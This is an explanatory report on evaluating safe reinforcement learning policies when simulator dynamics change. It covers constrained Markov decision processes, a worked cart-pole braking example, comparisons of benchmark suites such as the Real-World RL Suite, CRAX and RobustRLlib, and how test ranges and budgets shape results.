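# Testing safe reinforcement learning agents under changed dynamics in continuous control benchmarks

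## What is a safe reinforcement learning agent, and why test it in environments it was not trained in?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A safe reinforcement learning agent must also keep some measured harm, such as the time a robot spends outside its joint limits, below a level that its designers choose. Researchers usually train these agents in a simulator, where mistakes cause no physical damage, and often test them in the same simulator. Real machines differ from their simulators and change with use, so an agent that stays within its limits in the training simulator may exceed them elsewhere.

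### A cart, a pole and a track with limits

A common practice problem is the cart-pole swing-up. A cart slides along a straight track with a pole hinged to it. The pole starts hanging down, and the agent has to swing it upright and balance it there by pushing the cart left or right. At every time step, the agent reads the state of the system (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn) and chooses an action, in this case a force. Because the force can take any value within a range, this is a continuous control problem, as is setting the torques at a robot's joints. The simulator then computes the next state using a rule called the dynamics, written p(s' | s, a), which gives the probability of the next state s' given the current state s and action a.

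The agent also receives a reward at each step. In the usual version of the task, the reward is between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the pole is upright and the cart is nearly still in the middle of the track, and close to 0 when the pole hangs down. One complete attempt is called an episode, and the total reward over an episode is called the return. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps the agent's observations to actions. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

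The agent must also keep the cart within a permitted range on its track, x_l < x < x_r. The cost is 1 at each step the cart is outside this range and 0 at every other step. This safety limit is one of the constraints in the Real-World RL Suite, a collection of simulated control tasks by Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*).

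Return is a poor measure of how long the cart spends outside the range. Suppose one policy moves the cart far from the middle, gets the pole up after 100 steps and spends 60 of those steps outside the range. Another policy keeps the cart inside, needs several smaller swings, and has the pole up after 150 steps. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the first earns a return of roughly 900 and the second roughly 850, so ranking by return places the policy with 60 violations first. The reward includes a term for keeping the cart near the middle, but multiplies it by how upright the pole is. During the swing-up, when the cart is most likely to stray, the reward is therefore close to zero wherever the cart is.

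Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) argue in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that average return is a poor basis for judging an agent meant for a real system, where safety can matter much more than maximising return. A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each safety violation, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can calculate beforehand which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They recommend recording violations as a cost, separate from the reward, and limiting that cost directly.

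### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard way to write down such a limit is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of the states, actions, dynamics and reward already described, together with a cost c and a budget B. The agent's problem is to find the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ B,

where J_r(π) is the expected sum of rewards over an episode and J_c(π) is the expected sum of costs. "Expected" means averaged over all the episodes that could occur, since the starting state varies and the policy or the dynamics may also involve chance.

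Some papers use the total cost, some discount later steps so they count less, and some take the average per step. A budget of 25 violations in an episode of 1,000 steps is the same requirement as an average cost of 0.025 per step, so a reader comparing two papers has to check which measure each one uses.

Whatever its unit, the budget limits an average, so single episodes may go far above it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example with a budget of 25. A policy has no violations in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within the budget, although one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. On the track, this could be a cart that has no violations from most starting positions but runs off the end from a few.

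Costs are also averaged over time within an episode. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that low costs early can offset high costs later, so a policy may meet its overall cost limit and still behave unacceptably after certain events.

Stricter definitions exist. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven, including one that requires the total cost to stay within its threshold with probability 1 and another that requires the same of the cost at every step. They count the expected total among the most popular formulations, which they attribute to its convenience, because expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward and methods for handling one carry over to the other. That is a reasonable motive for an algorithm designer, but it means that "safe" in most of this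 literature describes an agent whose total cost stays within a threshold on average, which is much weaker than what an engineer would mean by the word.

### Safe when, and safe where?

An agent that stays within budget at one stage of training or use may exceed it at the next.

At the start of training, an agent tries actions more or less at random, so on a real track it would drive the cart into the end stops many times before it learned anything. Ray and colleagues were mainly concerned with this problem, called safe exploration, and they recommend measuring the total cost accumulated during training separately from the cost of the final policy. Some methods add a safety layer to the agent and have completed training with no violations. Others allow violations during training and aim only for a final policy that respects the limits. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*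 (2026), Lagrangian methods, which raise or lower the weight on cost as training proceeds, do not guarantee that the agent will avoid violations during training. These violations may not matter if all the training takes place in a simulator.

Researchers also test the finished policy in the nominal environment, the unmodified simulator setting where it trained. They stop the learning, run the policy for a number of episodes, and compare its average cost with B. An agent that has solved its CMDP passes this test by definition.

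This report examines what happens when a finished policy runs, unchanged, in an environment with different dynamics. A CMDP has a single dynamics rule p, and the expected cost depends on both p and the policy. Training aims for J_c(π, p_nominal) ≤ B, but safe use on a changed machine requires J_c(π, p_changed) ≤ B, which the first inequality does not imply. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) similarly distinguishes a training phase in simulators, where violations are allowed, from a test phase in the real world, where they are not. Its agent keeps learning during the test phase, however, while a fixed policy cannot adjust to the new dynamics.

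### Why dynamics change

*Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) describes how ageing gears and bearings increase a robot arm's friction, its backlash (the play between gear teeth) and how far its joints give under load, with some joints affected more than others. Other changes come and go within a day. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) models motors that can deliver less torque as they heat up and less speed when the voltage drops, so the same command can produce a weaker push in a hot motor than in a cold one. For flying robots, *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026) lists changes in wind, payload and battery state, along with hardware degradation. In the Rusting Pendulum, a toy problem from *Position* (2026), friction at the pivot grows over time, and a fixed policy trained at low friction never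 learned the larger torques that a rusty pendulum needs.

Often the agent cannot observe any of this directly. As Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues note, a physical system seldom measures the wear on its own motors, its sensors may be faulty or uncalibrated, and two robots of the same design can behave differently. A badly calibrated sensor doesn't change the physics of the machine, but it makes the policy act on a wrong reading, so the results of its actions differ from those in training.

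Even a new, cold, perfectly calibrated machine differs from its simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) attributes much of the difference to contact. Real materials deform, and real surfaces stick, slip and separate, while simulators use contact at single points, simplified friction or springs and dampers. Wrong physical parameters and numerical time-stepping add error. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes simulators with wrong parameters from those that lack a mechanism altogether, and observes that either kind of gap grows in closed loop. The policy chooses each action from the state its previous action produced, so a small error in one step changes the next action, which changes the state again.

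Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, use "model misspecification" to mean training an agent in one environment and deploying it in a different, perturbed version of that environment. "Constrained model misspecification" means that the agent must also satisfy constraints there. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet investigated how misspecification affects constraints at test time. Research on robust reinforcement learning dealt with uncertain dynamics but typically without constraints, while research on constrained reinforcement learning often assumed that the environment would not change. In 2025, *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* still called the combination of the two "relatively underexplored".

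### The same policy with a heavier pole

The equations of motion for the cart and pole show how safety can disappear while the policy stays exactly the same. In the version that *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (2025) sets out, the acceleration of the cart is

(F + m_p l ω² sin θ − m_p g sin θ cos θ) / (m_c + m_p sin² θ),

where F is the push, θ the pole's angle from upright, ω its rate of turn and g gravity. The cart's mass m_c is 1 kg, the pole's mass m_p is 0.1 kg, its length l is 0.5 m, and the push cannot exceed 10 newtons in either direction.

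For example, the cart might be moving right at 1.5 metres per second towards the limit of its range, with the pole on the right-hand side, swinging down through the horizontal at 4 radians per second. If the policy brakes with the full 10 newtons, the formula gives a deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared. With a 0.5 kg pole instead, the deceleration at that moment is only 4.0, because there is more mass to stop and the heavier pole pulls the cart outward more strongly as it swings. If the policy keeps braking at full force, the cart stops after about 14 cm with the light pole and about 36 cm with the heavy one. A policy that starts to brake 20 cm from the limit is therefore safe with the light pole, but with the heavy one the cart stops about 16 cm past the limit.

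Reacting to what it observes does not help the policy here, because it is already pushing as hard as it can. It would have to brake earlier, and training, if anything, discourages that. When keeping the cart inside its range reduces reward, the policy that solves the CMDP tends to use its whole budget, because leaving any of it unused would mean less reward. This leaves no margin for a heavier pole.

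Return is no better an indicator of unsafe behavior in the changed environment than in the original one. With the heavy pole, the policy might still swing the pole up and balance it for most of the episode, getting nearly the same return, while the cart leaves its range on every swing. With a pole too heavy to lift, the policy might move the cart back and forth inside the range, getting almost no return but incurring no cost. Cost therefore has to be measured under the new dynamics to determine whether the policy is still safe.

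To make that measurement, researchers apply a perturbation, which is a deliberate change to the simulator such as a heavier pole or a delayed action, and run the fixed policy in the perturbed environment. Some methods also train on a few perturbed environments to try to produce a policy that tolerates change. A fair test of those methods needs held-out environments, which are perturbed environments not used in training. Whether an environment is held-out therefore depends on how the agent was trained. For example, an environment with a 0.5 kg pole is held-out for an agent trained only with the nominal pole, but not for one that also trained with the 0.5 kg pole.

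## What do the benchmarks change, and what do they count as unsafe?

Researchers can change four physical properties of the cart-pole in the Real-World RL Suite: the pole's mass, the pole's length, the damping (resistance to motion) of its hinge, and the damping of the cart's slider. A test of safety under changed dynamics needs to both change the physics and record safety violations. Some similar suites from other research groups only record violations, and others only change the physics.

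### The Real-World RL Suite

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released the suite as open-source code in 2020 and published a journal version of their paper in 2021. The suite is based on nine difficulties that they and their collaborators had met when applying reinforcement learning to real systems. An agent on a real system has to learn from little data, cope with delays, handle many inputs and outputs, respect constraints, and control a machine that it can only partly observe and that changes over time. Its designers may have several goals or specify them badly. They may also need decisions within milliseconds, have only old logs to train on, and have to explain the agent's behaviour to the people who run the machine. The suite covers all of these difficulties except the last, because explanations are hard to score objectively.

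The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots that run on the physics engine MuJoCo. Each of four bodies has two tasks: a cart-pole swings up or balances, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot each walk or run, and a humanoid stands or walks. At each step, the cart-pole's policy takes in five numbers and outputs one, while the humanoid's takes in 67 and outputs 21. Each body has its own constraints and list of physical quantities that researchers can change.

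| Body | Constraints | Quantities that researchers can change |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Cart position; cart acceleration; pole speed near upright | Pole length; pole mass; hinge damping; slider damping |
| Walker | Joint angles; joint speeds; dangerous falls; upright torso | Thigh length; torso length; joint damping; contact friction |
| Quadruped | Joint angles; joint speeds; upright body; force on the feet | Shin length; torso density; joint damping; contact friction |
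| Humanoid | Joint angles; joint speeds; upright body; force on head and torso; force on the feet | Joint damping; contact friction; head size |

At each step the simulator returns true or false for every constraint, and a researcher can turn each "false" into a cost of 1. The cart-pole's speed constraint, for example, is false only when the pole is near upright and turning too fast. Since each result is only true or false, a foot force just above the limit gets the same cost as one ten times the limit.

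All the built-in constraints concern damage the robot could do to itself, although users can add others. The suite has no built-in budget, so two papers that use the same task and constraint may allow different amounts of violation.

A setting called the safety coefficient controls how strict a task's limits are. At 1 the limits have their default values. Lowering the coefficient makes them stricter, and at 0 the task is probably unsolvable. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tried 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

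The coefficient changes the cost function, not the dynamics or the budget, so the same cart movement can be safe at 0.8 and a violation at 0.2. A policy might go over budget because the pole is heavier or because the limit is tighter, so a reader needs to know both settings to interpret the result. The coefficient also has no physical unit, so 0.5 on the cart-pole may not be as strict as 0.5 on the humanoid.

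To change the physics, a researcher picks a quantity, a schedule for how its value changes, and the number of episodes between changes. The value can stay constant, take a new random value each time, or move in small random steps. It can drift in one direction until it reaches a bound, as when a part wears out, or drift and then jump back, as when the part is replaced. It can also move up and down between two bounds. The value stays fixed within an episode, so these schedules cannot represent a robot that picks up a heavy box halfway through.

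A buffer between the agent and the simulator creates the delays. With an action delay of n steps, the simulator carries out at time t the action the agent chose at time t − n. With an observation delay of n steps, the agent receives the state from n steps ago. Researchers can also delay the reward.

The noise settings add random errors to observations or actions. A sensor can also drop out and read zero for some number of steps, or get stuck at its last reading. Motor commands can fail in the same two ways. Another setting makes the agent repeat each action for several steps, which imitates a computer too slow to choose a new action at every step. Researchers can also pad the observations with meaningless random numbers.

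### What the suite's first experiments measured

In 2020, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained two agents, D4PG and DMPO, which were then among the strongest on the Control Suite. D4PG learns a deterministic policy and DMPO a stochastic one. Neither had any special means of handling the suite's difficulties. Each trained for 30,000 episodes, with five seeds, on the cart-pole swing-up and on walking with the other three bodies.

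In most of these experiments the difficulty was present during training, so the agents could adapt to it. Their returns still fell as action or observation delays grew towards 20 steps. Reward delays did much less harm. Performance dropped a lot only when the delay reached around 100 steps, except on the humanoid, where it fell sooner. Returns also fell substantially when sensors dropped out or stuck. Adding meaningless inputs made little difference to the final return on the cart-pole, walker and quadruped. The quadruped tolerated repeated actions better than the cart-pole or the walker despite having more joints to control, probably because a four-legged body is naturally stable. When the physics varied between episodes, the agents learned more slowly as the range of variation widened.

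The researchers then combined mild versions of most of the difficulties. Each had done little harm alone, but together they cut D4PG's mean return from about 860 to 482 on the cart-pole and from 934 to 103 on the humanoid. With the medium settings, the returns fell to 175 and about 1. DMPO did no better, and on the humanoid even the mild combination cut its return from 788 to about 1. These agents date from 2020 and were not designed for such conditions, so their results are a baseline for later methods and don't show what agents can do now.

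Only one of the experiments tested a trained policy under changed physics. The researchers took a D4PG policy trained in the nominal environment and varied each physical quantity in turn. Performance dropped, and in many cases the policy failed completely. However, the researchers measured task performance, not how often the policy violated constraints, so the result does not show whether the failures were unsafe.

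The safety experiments did not change the physics. In the first experiment, the agents ignored the constraints, and the researchers counted violations after training at each value of the safety coefficient. Violations increased as the coefficient fell. On the cart-pole, the agents violated the constraints even at a coefficient of 1, mostly while the cart was moving back and forth to swing the pole up.

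In the second, the researchers held the coefficient at 0.5 and trained the agents on a mixed reward,

r_m = (1 − α) r_b + α r_c,

where r_b is the usual task reward, r_c is the number of constraints satisfied at that step, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Raising α soon reduced violations, but raising it too far ruined performance on the task. This is the difficulty with penalties that Ray and colleagues had described.

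The combined settings also leave out the safety constraints. The suite had everything needed to test constraints under changed dynamics, but its own first experiments did not combine them. Mankowitz and colleagues ran such tests in the same year.

### Where a change can enter

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), released in October, is a library of training methods with a shared set of tests for them. It sorts changes that make a policy's task harder, such as a longer pole, a stuck sensor or a late command, by where they occur between the agent and its environment. The table gives one setting from each of its six categories. Hopper, which appears in several of them, is a simulated one-legged robot.

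| Where the change enters | What is different | One setting from Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | How the machine responds to an action | Hopper's motors have 80% of their normal strength |
| Observations | What the policy receives | Each of Hopper's readings has a random error, with a standard deviation of 10% of that reading's usual spread |
| Actions | Which command reaches the motors | Every motor command on Hopper is 0.05 too high |
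| Reward or cost | The feedback on each step | The reward has a random error during training, with a standard deviation of 0.5 |
| Timing | When readings or commands arrive | Hopper's commands arrive one control step, or 8 milliseconds, late |
| Scene | How the task looks or is laid out | The goal in a pushing task is 0.25 metres away from its usual place |

Several of these categories overlap with changed dynamics in the sense of the CMDP. Suppose a faulty motor turns the chosen action a into some other action ã with probability A(ã | s, a). The next state then follows the rule

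p̃(s' | s, a) = Σ A(ã | s, a) p(s' | s, ã),

where the sum runs over all the actions ã that the motor might carry out (for continuous actions it becomes an integral). The physics of the machine, p, is the same as before, but the policy now faces p̃. A faulty motor and a heavier pole are therefore the same kind of problem for the policy, even though they have different causes.

A delay is harder to handle. When commands arrive n steps late, the next state depends on an action the agent chose n steps ago, so the current state and action are no longer enough to predict it. A policy that receives only the current state therefore lacks information it needs, however well it was trained. An observation error, such as one from a badly calibrated sensor, has the same effect as running a different policy in the same physics. All of these changes can push the expected cost over the budget.

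Errors in the reward don't change how a trained policy behaves, because it chooses actions from observations without using the reward. Chen and colleagues therefore add their reward errors during training and then test in the normal environment. An error in the cost signal during a test would also leave the robot's behaviour unchanged, but it would make the measured cost inaccurate.

Changes to the scene matter most for policies that work from camera images, which a blurred picture or a different colour may be enough to disrupt. Some scene changes, such as moving a goal or an object, can alter the observations, the dynamics and the reward at the same time.

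Chen and colleagues also classify changes by how they are generated, as random, fixed at a chosen value, or adversarial, meaning that a program picks the change to do as much harm as possible. One adversarial setting pushes each motor command in the opposite direction to the one the policy chose. A change can also develop within an episode, which the schedules of the Real-World RL Suite do not allow. In one Hopper test, the motors weaken steadily from full strength to 80% over 1,000 steps. In another, a 60-newton push hits the robot's torso every 250 steps.

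### Which suites have both costs and changed physics?

In Safety Gym, built by Ray and colleagues, robots move around a flat world and incur costs in particular places, such as near a hazard. Safety-Gymnasium, by Ji and colleagues (2023), has similar navigation tasks and adds locomotion tasks with speed limits. Its four-legged Ant, for example, incurs a cost whenever it moves faster than 2.62 metres per second. Neither suite includes changes to the robot's physics as a standard feature.

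*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer suite in the same tradition, released in June 2026. The suite runs on graphics processors, and on three shared tasks it simulated 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium at its best. It has eight tasks with five types of constraint: hazards, speed, height, contact with the ground, and the boundary of a permitted area.

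Some of its costs depend on how serious the violation is. In one task, a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling, and the cost grows with how far it exceeds the height limit. In another, the cost is higher when a walker steps into the middle of a hazard than when it touches the edge. A total cost of 25 therefore means something different here than in the Real-World RL Suite, where it would mean 25 violations.

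CRAX has three levels of difficulty, none of which changes the robot's body or motors. At higher levels the ceiling drops from 1.30 to 1.00 metres, the speed limit falls to half of what an unconstrained robot reaches, and the hazards become more numerous or closer together. These changes resemble a lower safety coefficient because they alter only the limits or the obstacles. In one task the goal also starts to move, which changes how the state evolves, but the robot still responds to each command as before. A policy that stays within budget at the third level has therefore passed a hard test of constraint satisfaction, but it has not been tested with a heavier robot or weaker motors.

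The cost limits also have to be tight enough to separate safe agents from unsafe ones. On two of CRAX's easiest tasks, even an agent that ignored the cost finished within the budget of 25, so any method would look safe there. A policy tested under changed dynamics may likewise stay within budget only because the limit is loose.

RRLS, by Zouitine and colleagues (2024), has the opposite contents. It offers six MuJoCo tasks with altered physics but no safety costs.

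*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is much broader, with over sixty tasks and disturbances to observations, rewards, actions and the environment. A researcher can lengthen a robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5, change the wind or gravity, or add a second robot arm that gets in the way of the first. In one experiment, a large language model chose the disturbances.

Nine of the tasks in Robust Gymnasium have safety constraints, such as a speed limit or a requirement not to fall. When Gu and colleagues tested safe agents, they disturbed a walker's actions, observations and cost signal, but did not change its physics. They also applied these disturbances during training, so the experiments do not show how a policy trained in the normal environment performs under a change it did not encounter in training. Robust Gymnasium includes both safety costs and changes to physics, but not every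 task supports every kind of disturbance, so researchers who want to combine the two first need to check that the task allows it.

Safe-control-gym, by Yuan and colleagues (2022), simulates a cart-pole and simple flying robots, with constraints on their states and inputs. Researchers can disturb the commands and measurements, and can change inertial properties such as mass. These machines are simpler than a humanoid, so it is easier to work out why a policy failed, but they lack the ground contacts that cause much of the difference between simulators and real robots.

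RobustRLlib also has both, but only in a small part of its tests. Its main comparison covers 220 changed settings and measures only task performance. In the test with a cost budget, a simulated Franka robot arm opens a drawer while friction, mass, damping and delay vary. The arm incurs a cost at its joint limits, and an episode counts as safe if the total cost stays below 20. Chen and colleagues define safety for a second robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid, as staying upright for 20 seconds. This is a sensible measure, but it doesn't cover joint limits or contact forces.

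| Suite | Described by | Safety costs | Changed physics | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Ray and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Real-World RL Suite | Dulac-Arnold and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Possible, but not in its first experiments |
| safe-control-gym | Yuan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Ji and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| RRLS | Zouitine and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
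| Robust Gymnasium | Gu and colleagues | On nine tasks | Yes | Not in its experiments with safe agents |
| CRAX | Tomilin and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| RobustRLlib | Chen and colleagues | On some tasks | Yes | Yes, on the drawer task |

Research on safety and research on robustness still look rather separate in 2026. Chen and colleagues compare RobustRLlib with six other libraries and suites but do not list which ones have safety constraints. Tomilin and colleagues compare CRAX with twenty others but do not list which ones can change the physics, and they leave out the Real-World RL Suite.

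### How realistic are the changes?

Real machines have delayed commands, noisy sensors and worn joints, so the kinds of change in these suites are mostly realistic. The sizes of those changes are harder to defend, because researchers have seldom based them on measurements.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues chose their changes largely for their effect on the agents. They varied physical quantities that they expected to alter the best policy, and set the levels of the combined difficulties after studying how the agents performed. For three of the four bodies, they varied a length: the cart-pole's pole, the walker's thigh or the quadruped's shin. The widest range for the shin runs from 0.25, its default, to 2.0. Wear does not lengthen a leg, and a modelling error would not plausibly make a shin eight times too long. At that end of the range, the policy is in effect controlling a different robot.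 The longer pole is easier to justify, since a robot might have to handle a longer tool than the one it trained with.

The humanoid test varies joint damping, which can change on a real machine as its joints age. But the paper gives the default damping as 0.1 and the mildest range as 0.6 to 0.8, so even the mildest setting multiplies the damping by at least six.

Settings chosen in this way are still useful for comparing methods, because a comparison is uninformative if every method succeeds or every method fails. But a policy's failure at one of these settings is weak evidence that it would fail on a real robot. The labels "easy", "medium" and "hard" describe how much the settings affected two agents from 2020, not how often a real machine would meet these conditions.

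In the main comparison in RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues take three walking and running robots and multiply gravity, body dimensions or motor strength by 0.9 and 1.1, then by 0.8 and 1.2, and so on to 0.6 and 1.4. They test every method on the same changes, which keeps the comparison fair, but changes of the same percentage are not equally likely in practice. A motor may well lose 10% of its strength, whereas gravity varies by less than 1% across the Earth's surface. Changing gravity in a simulator can only roughly stand in for an error in the robot's weight, because a heavier robot is also harder to speed up and slow down.

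Chen and colleagues based another group of settings on published work with real robots. One Hopper test follows OmniH2O (He and colleagues, 2024), a system for controlling a humanoid robot. The test varies the mass of the Hopper's parts between 0.81 and 1.17 times normal and friction between 0.38 and 1.06 times normal, and it delays commands by one or two steps. A test with a pushing arm follows Peng and colleagues (2018), who trained a robot arm in simulation with randomly varied physics. This test varies the mass of the arm's parts from 0.03 to 32 times normal and the joint damping from 0.02 to 1,800 times normal.

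These settings have some connection to hardware, since both projects later ran their policies on real robots. But engineers deliberately make training ranges wide so that the real robot will fall somewhere inside them. A range from 0.03 to 32 reflects how much uncertainty a designer wanted to cover, and no real arm's mass varies that much. The ranges for the Hopper test also come from a humanoid, and there is no particular reason to expect a one-legged robot to vary by the same proportions.

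Two of RobustRLlib's settings do come from measurements. They belong to a task in which a two-armed robot inserts a battery into a computer mouse, controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Logs from the real robot showed a delay of 83 milliseconds before it carried out a command and an error of 0.020 radians (about 1.1 degrees) in the commands. Chen and colleagues used these values as the second of four levels, so readers can tell which tests are milder than the conditions on the real robot and which are harsher, which they cannot do with the round percentages.

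The battery task has no cost budget, though, so no one has yet used its measured settings to test whether a policy stays within one. The drawer task has a budget, but its longest delay is about 67 milliseconds, shorter than the delay logged on the battery robot. The two robots run different kinds of policy, and the drawer robot might well respond faster. Without logs from a real arm opening a drawer, we can't tell whether a 67-millisecond delay is severe or typical.

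## How is a test across held-out environments set up?

Researchers usually run a test-time sweep, in which they test one fixed policy at a series of values of a physical parameter, such as the length of the cart-pole's pole, and record the reward and cost at each value. The result depends on several choices in the setup, and changing one can make the same policy fail instead of pass.

### One sweep from start to finish

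Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran a sweep on the cart-pole swing-up. The safety constraint limited the cart's position, with a safety coefficient of 0.30, which permits a narrower part of the track than the default. The budget was 100, so the cart could spend up to 10% of a 1,000-step episode outside that range.

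The paper formally sets the budget on discounted costs, where a violation t steps into the episode counts as 0.99^t. These costs cannot total more than 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so any behaviour would satisfy a discounted budget of 100. The figure makes sense only as a limit on the undiscounted total over 1,000 steps.

Next they trained the agent for a million steps, or 1,000 full episodes, in the nominal environment, where the pole's length is 1.00. They did this from five seeds and froze the five resulting policies so that the test could not change them.

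Performance goes up and down during training, so researchers must choose which version of a policy to freeze. In RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues keep the last version of every policy except those trained with RFQI, a method that learns from stored data. For RFQI, they follow its original rule and report the best version, which can make a method look better than reporting the last one would.

Queeney and Benosman then varied the pole's length between 0.75 and 1.25 and ran each policy for ten episodes at each length. The estimated cost of the policy π_j, trained from seed j, at pole length ℓ is

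Ĵ_c(π_j, ℓ) = (1/10) Σ_i Σ_t c_t^(i),

where c_t^(i) is the cost at step t of episode i. The policy satisfies the constraint at that length if the estimate is at most 100. The same ten episodes give its average return. Plotting both averages against pole length shows how far the pole can change before the policy goes over budget, and whether the return gives any warning of it.

To compare training methods, researchers repeat the sweep at the same values for each method. Some methods need an adjustment first, such as adversarial training, in which a second program, the adversary, sometimes replaces the agent's action with a harmful one. Queeney and Benosman removed the adversary for the test so that every policy faced the same environments.

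### Three designs

Mankowitz and colleagues define each test by six items: the robot, its task, the constraint, the safety coefficient, the budget, and the parameter that changes. Their main comparison has six tests, all with a safety coefficient of 0.3. Three of them use the cart-pole swing-up task, which Queeney and Benosman also use. Mankowitz and colleagues limit how fast the pole turns near upright, while Queeney and Benosman limit where the cart goes, so the two papers measure different kinds of safety.

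Mankowitz and colleagues trained the robust agents on three values of each parameter and tested them on nine others, or ten for the quadruped. They trained every agent with five random seeds. One of the three training values was always the nominal one, so the robust agents learned about only two changed environments per parameter. During training, the agents acted only in the nominal environment, and at each step the simulator also computed the state that the same action would have led to under the other two values.

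| Robot and parameter | Nominal | Training values | Test values | Test values inside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, hinge damping | 0 | 0, 0.005, 0.01 | 0.0025 to 0.035 | 4 of 9 |
| Cart-pole, slider damping | 0.001 | 0.001, 1.7, 1.9 | 1.0 to 2.6 | 4 of 9 |
| Cart-pole, pole mass | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.8 | 4 of 9 |
| Walker, thigh length | 0.225 | 0.225, 0.20, 0.17 | 0.148 to 0.21 | 4 of 9 |
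| Walker, torso length | 0.3 | 0.3, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.42 to 0.57 | 0 of 9 |
| Quadruped, shin length | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.625, 0.70 | 0.85 to 1.2 | 0 of 10 |

Queeney and Benosman used five tasks, again with five seeds, and the same budget of 100 for each task. Their method and the ordinary safe agent trained only in the nominal environment.

| Robot and task | Constraint | Safety coefficient | Parameter varied in the test | Nominal | Test range |
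|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, swing-up | Cart position | 0.30 | Pole length | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Walker, walk | Joint speeds | 0.25 | Torso length | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Walker, run | Joint speeds | 0.30 | Torso length | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Quadruped, walk | Joint angles | 0.15 | Torso density | 1,000 | 500 to 1,500 |
| Quadruped, run | Joint angles | 0.30 | Torso density | 1,000 | 500 to 1,500 |

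Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) used the same tasks, limits and ranges for a different method in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*. The two papers are therefore easy to compare, but any peculiarity of the design affects both.

In RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues sort the 220 changed settings in their main comparison into four levels of severity, Q1 to Q4. They train each method from five seeds and run 20 episodes per setting. The episodes are paired, meaning that every policy faces the same sequence of random draws, so no method can come out ahead just by getting easier starting positions.

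The four levels order the settings for one robot and one parameter, but the size of the change at a given level can differ between robots. On Hopper, Q1 changes motor strength by 10% and Q4 changes it by 40%. On a robot arm that reaches for a target, Q1 cuts motor strength to 40% of normal, Q3 cuts it to 10%, and Q4 doubles it. An average over all the Q1 settings therefore mixes small changes with severe ones.

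The drawer task, which has the cost budget, uses a smaller design with three seeds, fourteen changed settings and 128 episodes per setting. Chen and colleagues shift one quantity at a time to a value below or above its training range, except for delay, which they only shift above it.

### How the range and the limit shape the result

The percentage of test environments in which a policy is safe means little without the range those environments cover. Suppose a policy stays within budget only for pole lengths from 0.9 to 1.1. If the test lengths are evenly spaced from 0.75 to 1.25, the policy is safe in about 40% of the environments. With a range from 0.5 to 1.5 it is safe in about 20%, and with a range from 0.9 to 1.1 it is safe in all of them. Even within one paper, the percentages for different robots may not be comparable. Queeney and Benosman vary the pole's length by 25% in each direction,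 the quadruped's density by 50%, and the walker's torso length by 67%.

The position of the nominal value in the range also matters, because some changes do harm in only one direction. If a policy is safe with every shorter pole in the test but fails once the length passes 1.1, it is safe in 70% of environments when the range is 0.75 to 1.25, but in only 20% when an equally wide range runs from the nominal value of 1.0 to 1.5.

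Queeney and Benosman centre each range on the nominal value, so their tests include mild changes close to the training environment, and perhaps some that make the task easier. Mankowitz and colleagues mostly change a parameter in one direction. In their tests, thighs only get shorter and torsos only get longer, with even the mildest torso test using one 40% longer than normal. The shins are between 3.4 and 4.8 times their normal length. A centred range suits measurement error, which could go either way, while a one-sided range suits wear or a load, where an engineer knows the direction in advance. Neither paper ties its ranges to a particular cause like these, so choosing between them is mostly a matter of how hard the test should be.

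The tightness of the constraint depends on both the safety coefficient and the budget. With a budget of 100, a policy with a nominal cost of 95 fails if its cost rises by 6%, while a policy with a nominal cost of 50 still passes if its cost doubles. The second policy started further below the budget, so passing with a longer pole doesn't necessarily mean it handles the change any better.

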